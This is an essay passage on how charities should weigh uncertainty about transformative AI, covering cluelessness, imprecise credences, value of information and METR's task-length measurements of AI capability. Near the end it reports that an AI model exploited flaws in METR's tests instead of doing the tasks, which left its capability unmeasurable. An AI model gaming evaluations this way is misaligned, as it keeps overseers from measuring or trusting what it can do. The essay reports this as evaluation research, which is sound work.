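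Some research done now makes later research by AI better. *Which questions can't we punt* suggests that AI may learn to answer questions within existing concepts before it can invent better ones. If so, people who clarify the concepts now would improve a lot of later research. One commenter added that doing some of the work yourself helps you automate it, just as it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do.

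Finally, AI may be able to do the research, but nobody may ask it to. AI companies say they will move AI labour into safety work when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. None of them has said what fraction they will move, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, an interview with a researcher who studies AI risk. Companies have strong reasons to want safe AI, and much weaker reasons to study a disease of poor villages. If AI labour becomes cheap, the foundation might be able to buy it, but would be competing with customers who can pay more.

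### Waiting until AI's effects are clear

The argument for waiting applies to campaigns and clinics as well as research. AI could change what projects cost, which laws can pass and what people value, so any plan made today may be wrong. On this view, charities should build up money and skills now and choose their projects later.

Whether to save the money depends partly on investment returns, but stopping the work also means losing people with rare skills to other jobs. If a fifth of a field's remaining specialists leave in each year of a pause, only about a third are left after five years, and few people then understand both the original problem and how AI has changed the world. Waiting also needs an end date. There will always be better information next year, and a charity that waits for AI's effects to settle may find that they keep changing for decades. It would at least need to say in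 advance which events would make it start again.

The team also pointed out that some knowledge should remain useful after the transition. AI could change how companies farm chickens, but it is less likely to change whether chickens can suffer, unless someone breeds chickens that can't. The team added that if AI is as likely to help a project as to harm it, the two effects may cancel out, leaving the present plan as the best guess, though philosophers dispute this kind of reasoning.

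The team's best objection to all three arguments is that they also count against much work on AI. If AI will solve hard problems, it may solve AI safety too. If nobody can predict the world after the transition, nobody can be sure today's AI laws or safety methods will suit that world. This uncertainty can also sharply reduce an AI project's expected value. Suppose a project makes one outcome of the transition 0.1 percentage points more likely and another 0.1 points less likely, and its staff are 60% sure that they are promoting the better one. Its expected effect is then 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of what it would be if they were certain. Some AI safety work may have done harm, because people worried about AI helped found and fund companies that sped it up.

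This symmetry is a good reason not to doubt only one kind of work, but it doesn't show that AI work loses its advantage. If uncertainty halves the value of both kinds, whichever was better before is still better. AI work may also lose less value, because some of it affects systems that companies are building now. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord responded to the uncertainty by recommending a portfolio of AI preparations that would hold up whether AGI came next year or after 2040.

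### Undercut or outweighed

The strongest reply to the team came from a commenter who accepted most of what it had written. He agreed that AI leaves a lot of other work about as valuable as before, but thought this hardly mattered, because the main reason to work on AI is its importance. If AI work is almost always more valuable than other work, a charity gains little from learning that the other work has kept its value.

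The team replied that it had deliberately chosen a narrower question, and that it doubted AI work is always more valuable. Choosing a narrower question is fair, but it limits what the essay can establish. The essay gives good reasons to reject the claim that other work is useless. It doesn't compare the value of AI work with that of anything else, so donors can't decide where to give based on it alone.

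The team's earlier *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) makes a related comparison, using a colleague's estimates of the good that work against existential risks of all kinds would do over the next 120 to 180 years. Projects that remove less than about 1.5 basis points of risk (a basis point is 0.01%) per billion dollars if they succeed are roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation's mosquito nets. Projects that remove many more are 10 to 50 times better than the nets. Surveys of researchers gave a range of 0.1 to 10 basis points for an effective project, so it is unclear whether such a project would beat the nets. Campaigns for cage-free eggs did at least as well as risk reduction in every plausible case, if one accepts Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much chickens can feel.

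These figures also have to account for the chance that a project has no effect or a bad one. Under one set of assumptions, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good. If a good effect would remove 10 basis points and a bad one would add 5, the expected reduction is 0.2 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 5), or 0.65 basis points.

Counting the distant future completely changes the comparison. Another colleague's model compares a future in which risk and value per year stay the same with one in which today's dangers soon pass and civilisation then grows very fast. The second is worth 110 million times as much as the first. A donor who accepts anything close to the second scenario will nearly always prefer to reduce existential risk. So people who disagree about whether AI work outweighs the rest are partly disagreeing about the next million years, and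 no study of malaria or farming can settle that.

Another commenter proposed a more moderate version of the original claim, in which AI removes 50 to 90% of the value of other work. That could still justify moving a lot of money. Suppose a project would be worth *k* times as much as the best AI project if one ignored AI's effects on both. It remains the better choice as long as

*k* × share of its value that it keeps > share of its value that the AI project keeps

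A non-AI project that starts out three times as valuable as an AI project and keeps half its value is still ahead, 1.5 to 1. If it keeps only 30%, it falls behind, 0.9 to 1. But if uncertainty also halves the AI project's value, the non-AI project is ahead again, 0.9 to 0.5. A 90% loss would change most choices, since few projects start out ten times as valuable as the alternative.

Clatterbuck agreed that AI can greatly reduce a project's value but didn't want to replace one general rule with another, because AI can also make a project more valuable. In the team's example, people are mainly stopped from making biological weapons by a lack of knowledge, so controls on the ingredients prevent few attacks. If AI made the knowledge common, the controls would matter much more. With invented numbers, if the share of would-be attackers who know enough rises from 1% to 10%, the controls stop ten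 times as many attacks. The first commenter thought such cases were rare, and that a project that looks excellent before accounting for AI won't usually look much better afterward. He is probably right about most projects, because their founders designed them for a world without transformative AI. The exceptions are mainly projects that address dangers AI increases. A third commenter thought funders were getting this backwards by cutting money for nuclear and pandemic risks while keeping it steady for global poverty and animals.

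A charity that accepts the team's argument may still change its work too little. One reader feared that people would ask whether AI makes their current work useless, find that it doesn't, and make only small changes, when they should be asking whether something else would now do much more good. The reader thought it would be surprising if the list of top problems were nearly the same with and without transformative AI. The team acknowledged the danger and said it hadn't tried to draw up the new list.

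*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, by a grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat, suggests the reader's fear was justified. The writer sees at least a 50% chance that AGI or transformative AI will arrive within one to six years, and thinks grantmakers who don't work on catastrophic risk aren't acting as if they believed it.

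## Malaria nets or Make-A-Wish: when uncertainty leaves no ranking

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) doubts that donors can rank even two charities whose merits look obvious and have nothing to do with AI. Yet people who argue about whether AI work matters more than other work usually assume that a careful donor could tell.

The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges special experiences for critically ill children in the United States, at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2013, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia spent a day as Batman's helper in San Francisco, while thousands of people lined the streets. That day cost about $105,000. By GiveWell's 2018 estimate, the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for just under $4,500. At that rate, the money for an average wish would save about 1.7 children, and the money for the Batman day about 23.

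The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that donors who want to do the most good should buy malaria nets, since "saving a life is better than making a wish come true". Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal. A child who survives malaria goes on to affect other people, who affect others in turn, for as long as there are people. Those effects could easily add up to more than the value of one life, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad.

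### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Ignorance of this kind is often harmless. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of both people's journeys, and then the journeys of everyone they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds changes which child. That child and its descendants will do things that another child and its descendants wouldn't have done, and one of them might become a dictator in the twenty-second century.

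The actual effects almost certainly don't cancel out. Suppose that helping her has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good. On average, their total is about 80 units away from zero, while the help itself might be worth only one. But the helper has no reason to expect the total to be negative rather than positive. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If the helper gives both stories the same probability, the unknown effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, so helping is better by one unit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no obstacle to choosing.

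Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when we have reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one act will tend to be much better than those of another, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Malaria nets meet all of these conditions. Children who survive grow up and have children, which increases the population. But parents who expect their children to survive also tend to have fewer, and studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the increase. Even if researchers settled that question, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on land and wildlife, but they also produce more inventions, and some philosophers think additional happy lives are good in themselves. Foreign-funded nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care.

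None of these reasons has an equal and opposite counterpart among the others, so the donor can't cancel them out in pairs as the helper could. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

### The maximality rule

A donor who can't weigh these reasons may have an imprecise credence, which is represented by a set of probability assignments rather than a single one. Each option's expected value then depends on which assignment is used. Under the maximality rule, the donor may choose any option unless another has a higher expected value on every assignment in the set.

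The tropical-disease foundation can use this rule to compare its field study with research capacity. As calculated earlier from the payoff table, the field study's expected lead is 7*p* − 2 units, where *p* is the probability of little change.

| Credence in little change | Field study's expected lead | What the foundation may fund under maximality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | −1.3 to −0.25 | Research capacity |
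| 20% to 50% | −0.6 to +1.5 | Either |
| 28% to 50% | −0.04 to +1.5 | Either |
| 30% to 50% | +0.1 to +1.5 | The field study |

When the board's credence runs from 20% to 50%, the rule permits either project, but the two are not tied, because a small advantage would break a tie. Suppose a partner offers to add 0.5 units to the value of research capacity. The field study's lead then runs from −1.1 to +1.0, so the board still has no ranking. The partner would have to add more than 1.5 units to make research capacity the better choice at every probability in the range. At a precise credence of 2/7, the projects would tie, and any bonus would decide between them.

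The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the rule. A board whose credence runs from 30% to 50% must fund the field study, but if one adviser persuades it that 28% is also acceptable, it loses its reason to prefer the study. Magnus Vinding made this objection in a 2026 essay competition on cluelessness, which drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, the researcher Jesse Clifton, and Anthony DiGiovanni, whose argument the essays were meant to attack. They withheld a prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

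Maximality can also permit an option that isn't best on any probability. Suppose a consultant offers to split the foundation's money equally between the field study and research capacity, for a fee worth 0.05 units, and each project yields half its benefit with half the money. The consultant's plan beats research capacity at 50% and the field study at 20%, so neither project beats it at every probability. Maximality therefore permits the plan when these are the only three options, even though one project or the other is better at any given probability. Elliott Thornley won the competition partly by pointing out that some way of choosing at random always beats an option like this. Here the board could toss a coin between the two projects, which has an expected value 0.05 units higher than the consultant's plan at every probability.

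A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits an option only if it is best on at least one acceptable probability. This would exclude the consultant. But it would also make it irrational to prefer the bets with known odds in Ellsberg's urn, as people commonly do. Maximality allows that preference. Mogensen finds no rule that is better than maximality in every respect, and concludes only that nobody can rule maximality out.

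### Mogensen's argument

His argument about the two charities has four premises:

1. The donor wants only to do the most good, and counts everyone equally whenever they live.
2. Almost all the difference in expected value between the two charities comes from possible effects on the distant future.
3. The evidence about those effects is so poor that at least one acceptable probability assignment favours Make-A-Wish.
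4. The donor follows the maximality rule.

It follows that the donor need not prefer the nets. The donor need not prefer Make-A-Wish either.

The second premise depends on how many people might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated, on what he considered conservative assumptions, that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a change in the risk of one in ten quadrillion, which is too small for any study to detect, is worth one life. If saving a child from malaria raises the risk by that much, perhaps by slightly worsening some environmental problem, the harm cancels the good of saving the child, and if it lowers the risk by that much, the good doubles.

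Mogensen admits that he can't prove the third premise, because philosophers have no agreed account of which probabilities a given body of evidence allows. He relies instead on a strong intuition that the evidence is ambiguous enough. The premise requires only that the favourable probability be acceptable, not that it be likely or popular.

These premises have implications that few people would accept. If nobody can compare the long-run effects of saving children with those of granting wishes, then probably nobody can compare the long-run effects of preventing malaria with those of spreading it. A donor who cares only about total consequences would then have no reason to prefer preventing it. Most people are more confident that spreading malaria is wrong than of any premise about imprecise credences. That is a good reason to doubt a premise, or to think that total consequences aren't all that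 matters, but it doesn't show where the mistake is.

Mogensen himself is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he can't state a decision theory that supports them, gives full weight to the distant future and accounts for how little anyone knows. He expects the same difficulty with GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that a donor must prefer work aimed at the distant future, such as warning people about dangerous AI, because nobody can observe whether it succeeds.

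Adding options can restore a ranking. If a donor worries that nets cause harmful population growth, then on the probabilities that support this worry, a good family-planning charity should do more good than Make-A-Wish. If some charity does better than Make-A-Wish in this way for every worry about nets, the liberal rule excludes Make-A-Wish. Maximality excludes it only if a single charity is better on every acceptable probability assignment. Mogensen also doubts that suitable charities always exist, since sensible-looking programmes have often failed or made things worse.

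Many funders don't accept the first premise. If the foundation aims to reduce one disease over the next twenty years, it can leave out most of the effects that make the charities impossible to compare. It still has to consider how AI might affect clinics and drugs in the 2030s, but not AI's effects over the next million years.

### Do the unknown effects of AI cancel?

The Rethink Priorities team defended keeping to present plans by arguing that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. Vaintrob and West used a similar idea to value cage-free pledges in a transformed world at roughly zero.

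These two arguments produce different totals. Suppose that, without AI, a pledge would do 10 units of good in its first ten years and 20 units later. If AI is equally likely to raise the later benefit to 30 or cut it to 10, the later effects average 20 and the total is 30. If AI is equally likely to make the later effects 20 units of good or 20 units of harm, they average zero and the total is 10. If AI is equally likely to double the later benefit to 40 or halve it to 10, the later effects average 25 and the total is 35. All three assumptions seem like fair ways to describe uncertainty about AI's effects, so a charity has to explain why it chose one.

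An expected effect of zero is a precise estimate, and it needs evidence just as an estimate of 5 or −5 does. The philosopher James Joyce gives an example of such evidence. Someone draws a coin from an urn. You don't know the coin's bias, but you know that for every coin in the urn that favours its grey side, another favours the other side equally. Your credence that the coin will land grey side up should be precisely one half, because you know the biases balance. Without that knowledge, a credence of one half is much harder to justify.

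Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. Coefficient Giving's scenarios include one in which AI makes the world rich enough to need less aid and one in which poor countries lose jobs and tax revenue. These scenarios have different causes, so the two possibilities don't balance out. AI's effect on the value of nets is a case of complex cluelessness, at least over the long run.

The harm a false zero does depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, a pledge had a 30% chance of mattering in a transformed world and, if it did matter, was equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 of harm. If the chance of good in that case could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the pledge's expected later effect is between −0.6 and +0.6. A pledge that also does 5 units of good before the change is then worth between 4.4 and 5.6, so the charity can safely treat the later effects as zero.

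Now suppose the transformed world could contain so many animals that the pledge does 1,000 units of good or harm there. The same range of odds gives an expected effect between −60 and +60. The total then runs from −55 to +65, so under maximality the charity no longer has to prefer the pledge to doing nothing. Vaintrob and West assumed that effects on future animals cancel out to answer people who said that huge numbers of those animals outweigh everything else, but the assumption is least secure when the numbers are that large. They may still be right to leave those animals out of the estimate, but they need a better reason than the assumption that the effects average to zero.

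### Two requirements for AI safety research

The problem also applies to AI safety work. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people haven't conceived of many of the futures that matter, so they can't assign probabilities to them. If so, analyzing the scenarios they have thought of, however carefully, won't show that a project does more good than harm overall.

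A project could avoid this difficulty if the case for it didn't depend on anything so hard to estimate. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni sets out two requirements for this, which he credits to Anni Leskelä. A project is outcome-robust if the change it aims for would be good overall. It is implementation-robust if the work would bring about that change without side effects that might outweigh it. Cotton-Barratt's conditions for a variable worth changing are similar but don't cover side effects.

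DiGiovanni's example of a project that fails the outcome requirement concerns space settlement. Safety researchers want people to keep control of the future, which might lead to humans settling other planets instead of AI with the wrong goals. He thinks it is unclear which would be better, because each could take so many different forms. People might take factory farms with them, for instance, while an AI might fill the planets with machines that feel nothing, or with machines that suffer.

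This doubt depends on counting all future beings. A funder who cares mainly about people alive today can be confident that preventing AI from killing them is good. Safety research then easily meets the outcome requirement, and the funder only has to ask whether the research would achieve its aim.

The work could fail that requirement if it made AI companies complacent. Suppose a company would release one powerful system with a 10% chance of disaster. A new safety method cuts the chance to 5% per system, but the company feels safer and releases three. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). With two releases it would be about 9.8%, slightly lower than without the method, so the funder needs to know how the company would respond.

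Safety work can also have side effects elsewhere. DiGiovanni mentions that it might prevent an AI takeover but make human extinction more likely in some other way, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. A researcher who measures only how well AI systems obey instructions would miss this effect.

Plans have backfired often enough to make the worry reasonable, but people disagree about what the failures show. In *AMA*, a 2026 question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni, a commenter asked for the clearest case of a plan that had looked good until people learned something new. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. People who give up beef may eat more chicken, and because chickens are much smaller, far more animals suffer. The commenter replied that he had known about this problem almost since he first got involved, so advocates had misjudged a known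 risk. He also thought people in effective altruism were now mostly refining ideas they had in 2016. DiGiovanni answered that they had known about such risks only vaguely and therefore given them too little weight.

The commenter's experience is some evidence that new objections to well-studied plans are becoming rarer. But it covers about ten years, and DiGiovanni's argument is about consequences over a vastly longer time. Another commenter gave the example of the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for eternal life and could hardly have accounted for modern warfare.

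### Settling on one number

Some Bayesians reply that a rational person must settle on a single probability for every claim, however thin the evidence. Expected value would then rank every pair of options, and cluelessness would need no special rule. Greaves allows that they may be right. She points out that people choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also face strong reasons on both sides and have no agreed way to weigh them, yet most manage to decide. She suspects that philosophers may not have found the real source of donors' discomfort.

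The foundation's choice of project shows less about its board's credences than it might seem to. Some argue that precise credences are unavoidable in practice, because a foundation that funds the field study acts as though little change has a probability of more than 2/7, whatever its board claims to believe. But a board that tossed a coin would also fund one of the projects, and nobody would infer its opinion about AI from the result.

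For a funder, this reply means writing down a best guess and following it. At 35%, the field study leads by 0.45 units, so the foundation should fund it. Another board with the same evidence might say 25% and train generalists, because the field study then trails by 0.25 units. Neither board has made an error, but each has to accept that its funding depended on a fairly arbitrary choice of number.

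Precise credences also don't guarantee the ranking that Singer wants. A donor who thinks nets are very slightly more likely to raise the risk of extinction than to lower it may have to prefer Make-A-Wish, because Bostrom's figures imply that even a tiny change in that risk can outweigh the lives nets save. The donor gets a definite answer, but it rests almost entirely on a guess about the distant future. *How to dissolve moral cluelessness about donating mosquito nets* recommends analyzing the effects further and then calculating expected value. This advice is good for birth rates, which researchers can measure, but helps much less with effects centuries away.

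Crisford (2026) offers a more practical reply in *A case for ignoring unawareness*. If DiGiovanni is right, there is no good reason to choose one act over another, so a donor loses nothing by assuming that he is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion. A donor who can't compare total consequences could decide based on those reasons, and compassion is a good reason to buy mosquito nets.

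### Losses over a sequence of choices

Another objection is that people with imprecise credences can pass up a guaranteed gain. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers you two bets, one after the other. Bet A pays $15 if a claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. If you accept both, you gain $5 whatever happens.

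Suppose your credence in the claim runs from 10% to 80%. Bet A's expected value then runs from +$12.50 to −$5, and bet B's from −$7.50 to +$10. If you consider each bet on its own, maximality lets you decline it, so you may decline both and miss the $5 that accepting both would guarantee. A person with a precise credence would never decline both, because bet A is worth accepting at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%.

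The foundation could make the same mistake with grants. It might reject a project that does well only if AI changes little, then a year later reject one that does well only if AI changes a lot, although the two together would have been good in every scenario. Defenders of imprecision reply that people should compare complete plans. Accepting both bets beats declining both on every probability, so maximality then rules out declining both. A funder can do this by reviewing its proposals together once a year. It also has to stick to its plan, because once it has rejected the first project, maximality permits it to reject the second.

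Some theorists avoid the loss with a different rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected value. If the foundation's credence in little change runs from 20% to 50%, and all the remaining credence could go to an abrupt transformation, the lowest expected values are 2.4 for the field study and 3.0 for research capacity, so the foundation would train generalists. Mogensen objects that the rule requires everyone to act as though the worst estimate were correct, and rationality surely doesn't demand that much pessimism.

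### Setting some effects aside

Under bracketing, a proposal Kollin and colleagues discussed in 2025, people base decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about. For a donor choosing between nets and wishes, this seems to favor the nets, which is the ordinary answer. The donor can tell that the nets are better for a child who would otherwise die of malaria and that the wish is better for the child who receives it. If the donor can't say which charity is better for anyone else, the choice depends on those two children, and the child who would otherwise die has more at stake.

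Bracketing has more than one version, and they can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the foundation could build a clinic that would bring 10 units of good to one of two villages and do 4 units of harm to the other by drawing away its nurses, and nobody can say which village would benefit. A third village would certainly lose 1 unit. In the bottom-up version, the foundation considers each village separately. It is clueless about the first two, so it counts only the third and should not build the clinic. In the top-down version, it looks for the largest group whose total it can judge. All three villages together gain 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 units, so it should build the clinic.

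The original paper rejected the bottom-up version, but one of the competition's prize-winning essays defended it, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so the total shouldn't override the only person with a clear complaint. Most funders would probably find this too restrictive, since almost any large project harms somebody.

Bracketing may not justify choosing the nets. DiGiovanni points out that buying nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If a donor has a clear view of how the nets would affect many of these people but can't tell whether the gains outweigh the losses, bracketing doesn't remove the original problem. Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni, Clifton and the essay's author doubt that the best-justified versions of bracketing will guide people's choices.

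If bracketing works, a funder should favour projects that help identifiable people in predictable ways. The nets and the policy study on medicine purchases would qualify. Safety research could qualify as a way to protect people alive today, but its effects on distant planets would not count. Vaintrob and West could also use bracketing to justify leaving out a pledge's effects in a transformed world, without claiming that those effects average zero.

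### Grading preferences and building capacity

Vinding's alternative to maximality is to say how strongly the evidence favours one option. One of his formulas takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values:

degree of preference = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

Suppose the foundation's credence in little change runs from 20% to 50%, and the rest is split equally between gradual and abrupt transformation. The field study's expected value then runs from 4.0 to 7.0, with a midpoint of 5.5, and that of research capacity runs from 4.6 to 5.5, with a midpoint of 5.05. The degree of preference is the difference between the midpoints divided by the sum of half the width of each range, which is 0.45 ÷ (1.5 + 0.45), or about 0.23. A score of 1 would mean that the field study's lowest value was as high as research capacity's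 highest. The foundation therefore has a weak preference for the field study, whereas under maximality it had no preference.

Clifton liked the idea but thought the edges of the ranges were hopelessly fuzzy. This matters here because lowering the bottom of the foundation's credence range from 20% to 5% would make the preference disappear. The range for the field study would then be 2.5 to 7.0 and the range for research capacity 4.15 to 5.5, so the score would fall to −0.03.

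Vinding suggests his approach would favour research that refines people's estimates and work that builds flexible resources. Many funders already favour flexible capacity without using a formula.

Building capacity solves the problem only if later decision-makers will know more about the effects that matter. DiGiovanni thinks people are probably getting slightly better at predicting long-term outcomes, and that very advanced AI may or may not overcome the problem. If a board in 2036 is as clueless about the distant future as today's board, it will have more money and staff but no better idea of how to use them.

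Capacity also has side effects. A safety programme may train some researchers who then join companies racing to build more powerful AI. Suppose a programme is worth 10 units if its graduates learn which work does good, the chance of this is between 10% and 70%, and its side effects are worth between −3 and +3 units. The programme's expected value then ranges from −2 to +10, so a funder who counts every consequence can't be sure it is better than doing nothing. The range would stay above zero if the chance of learning were at least 31%, or if the possible harm were smaller than 1 unit.

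The tropical-disease foundation has an easier decision if it counts only the effects on patients over the next twenty years. The generalists it trains might still take jobs outside health, but it can ask them later where they work and stop the programme if too few have stayed.

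## Forecasting and measuring AI: when research to reduce the uncertainty is worth its cost

Checking where its former trainees work would cost the tropical-disease foundation very little. Finding out what AI will do to village clinics by 2036 would cost far more, and the attempt might fail. Whether to pay for such research depends on the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to turn out if the people making it learn a fact first:

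value of information = expected payoff if they choose after learning the fact − expected payoff if they choose now

### What an answer is worth to the foundation

In the foundation's payoff table, the long field study is worth 12 units if there is little change, 4 if transformation is gradual and 0 if it is abrupt. In the same three scenarios, fast policy research is worth 3, 5 and 6 units, and general research capacity is worth 7, 6 and 2. If the scenarios are equally likely, the field study is the foundation's best choice today, with an expected value of 5.33 units.

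If the foundation knew the scenario in advance, it would fund the best project for that scenario and get 12, 6 or 6 units, an average of 8.00. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 8.00 − 5.33 = 2.67 units.

No researcher can promise perfect knowledge, but one might answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose the foundation learns only whether there will be little change. If the answer is yes, it funds the field study and gets 12. If the answer is no, the other two scenarios are equally likely and policy research is best, with an average of 5.5. The expected payoff is ⅓ × 12 + ⅔ × 5.5 = 7.67, a gain of 2.33. This answer is worth seven eighths as much as perfect knowledge, but answers to other questions would be worth less.

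| What the foundation learns before it chooses | Expected payoff | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.33 | 0 |
| Whether the transformation is gradual | 6.00 | 0.67 |
| Whether the transformation is abrupt | 7.33 | 2.00 |
| Whether there is little change | 7.67 | 2.33 |
| Which of the three scenarios comes about | 8.00 | 2.67 |

Information has no value for a decision it wouldn't change, however interesting it is. Suppose further research will move the probability of the "little change" scenario from 33% to either 30% or 37%, and leave the other two scenarios equally likely. The field study is the best choice at both figures, so the foundation shouldn't pay for the further research.

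The board may disagree about the probabilities behind these values, but that matters less here than it did for choosing a project. If two members split the remaining probability evenly, one who puts the chance of little change at 10% should value the answer at 0.9 units, and one who puts it at 60% should value it at 1.4. The value peaks at 2.5 when the chance is about 29%, where the field study and research capacity tie. The two members would fund different projects today, but both should be willing to give up as much as 0.9 units for the answer.

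Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose a research group predicts either little change or a transformation, and is right 80% of the time in either case. The probability that it predicts little change is ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.2, or 40%. If it does, the foundation should raise its estimate of the chance of little change to two thirds and fund the field study, which then has an expected payoff of 8.67. If the group predicts a transformation, the chance of little change falls to one ninth, and policy research is the best choice, with an expected payoff of 5.22. Before the forecast is known, the overall expected payoff is 0.4 × 8.67 + 0.6 × 5.22 = 6.60.

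| How often the forecast is right | Expected payoff | Value of the forecast | Largest share of the budget worth paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.67 | 2.33 | 30% |
| 80% | 6.60 | 1.27 | 19% |
| 60% | 5.53 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 55% | 5.33 | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes that payoffs rise in proportion to spending. A forecast that is right 55% of the time is better than a coin toss, but the foundation would fund the field study whatever the forecast was.

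Waiting for the 80% forecast also reduces the payoffs. If a two-year wait reduced each of them by a fifth, the foundation would get 0.8 × 6.60 = 5.28 units, slightly less than by choosing now. But many funders can use the same forecast. Ten foundations facing the same choice could together pay ten times as much for it as one could alone, so they have good reason to fund such research jointly.

### Measuring AI by how long people take

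Forecasts need to start from measurements. The best-known come from METR, the organisation that investigated Anthropic's progress in 2026, and rate an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

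A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person. The system usually finishes much faster. The horizon doesn't mean that the system can do half of all two-hour jobs, because the tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. METR's human testers also start with no background knowledge of the project, so two hours is roughly what a new employee would need. AI systems did worse when METR gave them messier tasks.

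In 2026 METR ran out of hard enough tasks. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. A system that solves almost every task fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half.

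Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in a test instead of doing the task, and the result depended mostly on how METR counted those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
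| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. The horizon of the best systems has been doubling about every four months, so the gap between the lowest and highest figures is about a year and a half of progress.

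Other sources of error are smaller. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested what happens if METR has misjudged how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress. He couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might still affect the doubling time.

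The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can be a much bigger step for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend from the early years, when progress was easier, could overestimate later progress.

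*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Progress on some capabilities was still exponential, but AI systems did much less well on tasks without automatic scoring. METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

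AI companies' own work gives another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents still completed less than half of the real two-to-four-hour tasks several months after METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR chose different tasks and estimated human time differently. The agents' success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

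*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The evidence for a gap is good. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is still fast progress, so the essay gives more reason to expect a delay than a halt.

Outsiders can't check much of the most important evidence. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted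 most of the evidence METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR told critics that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Even complete evidence of this kind wouldn't answer the foundation's question. AI systems might do a month of programming on their own while nurses in the villages work much as they do now.

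### How forecasts of AI have fared

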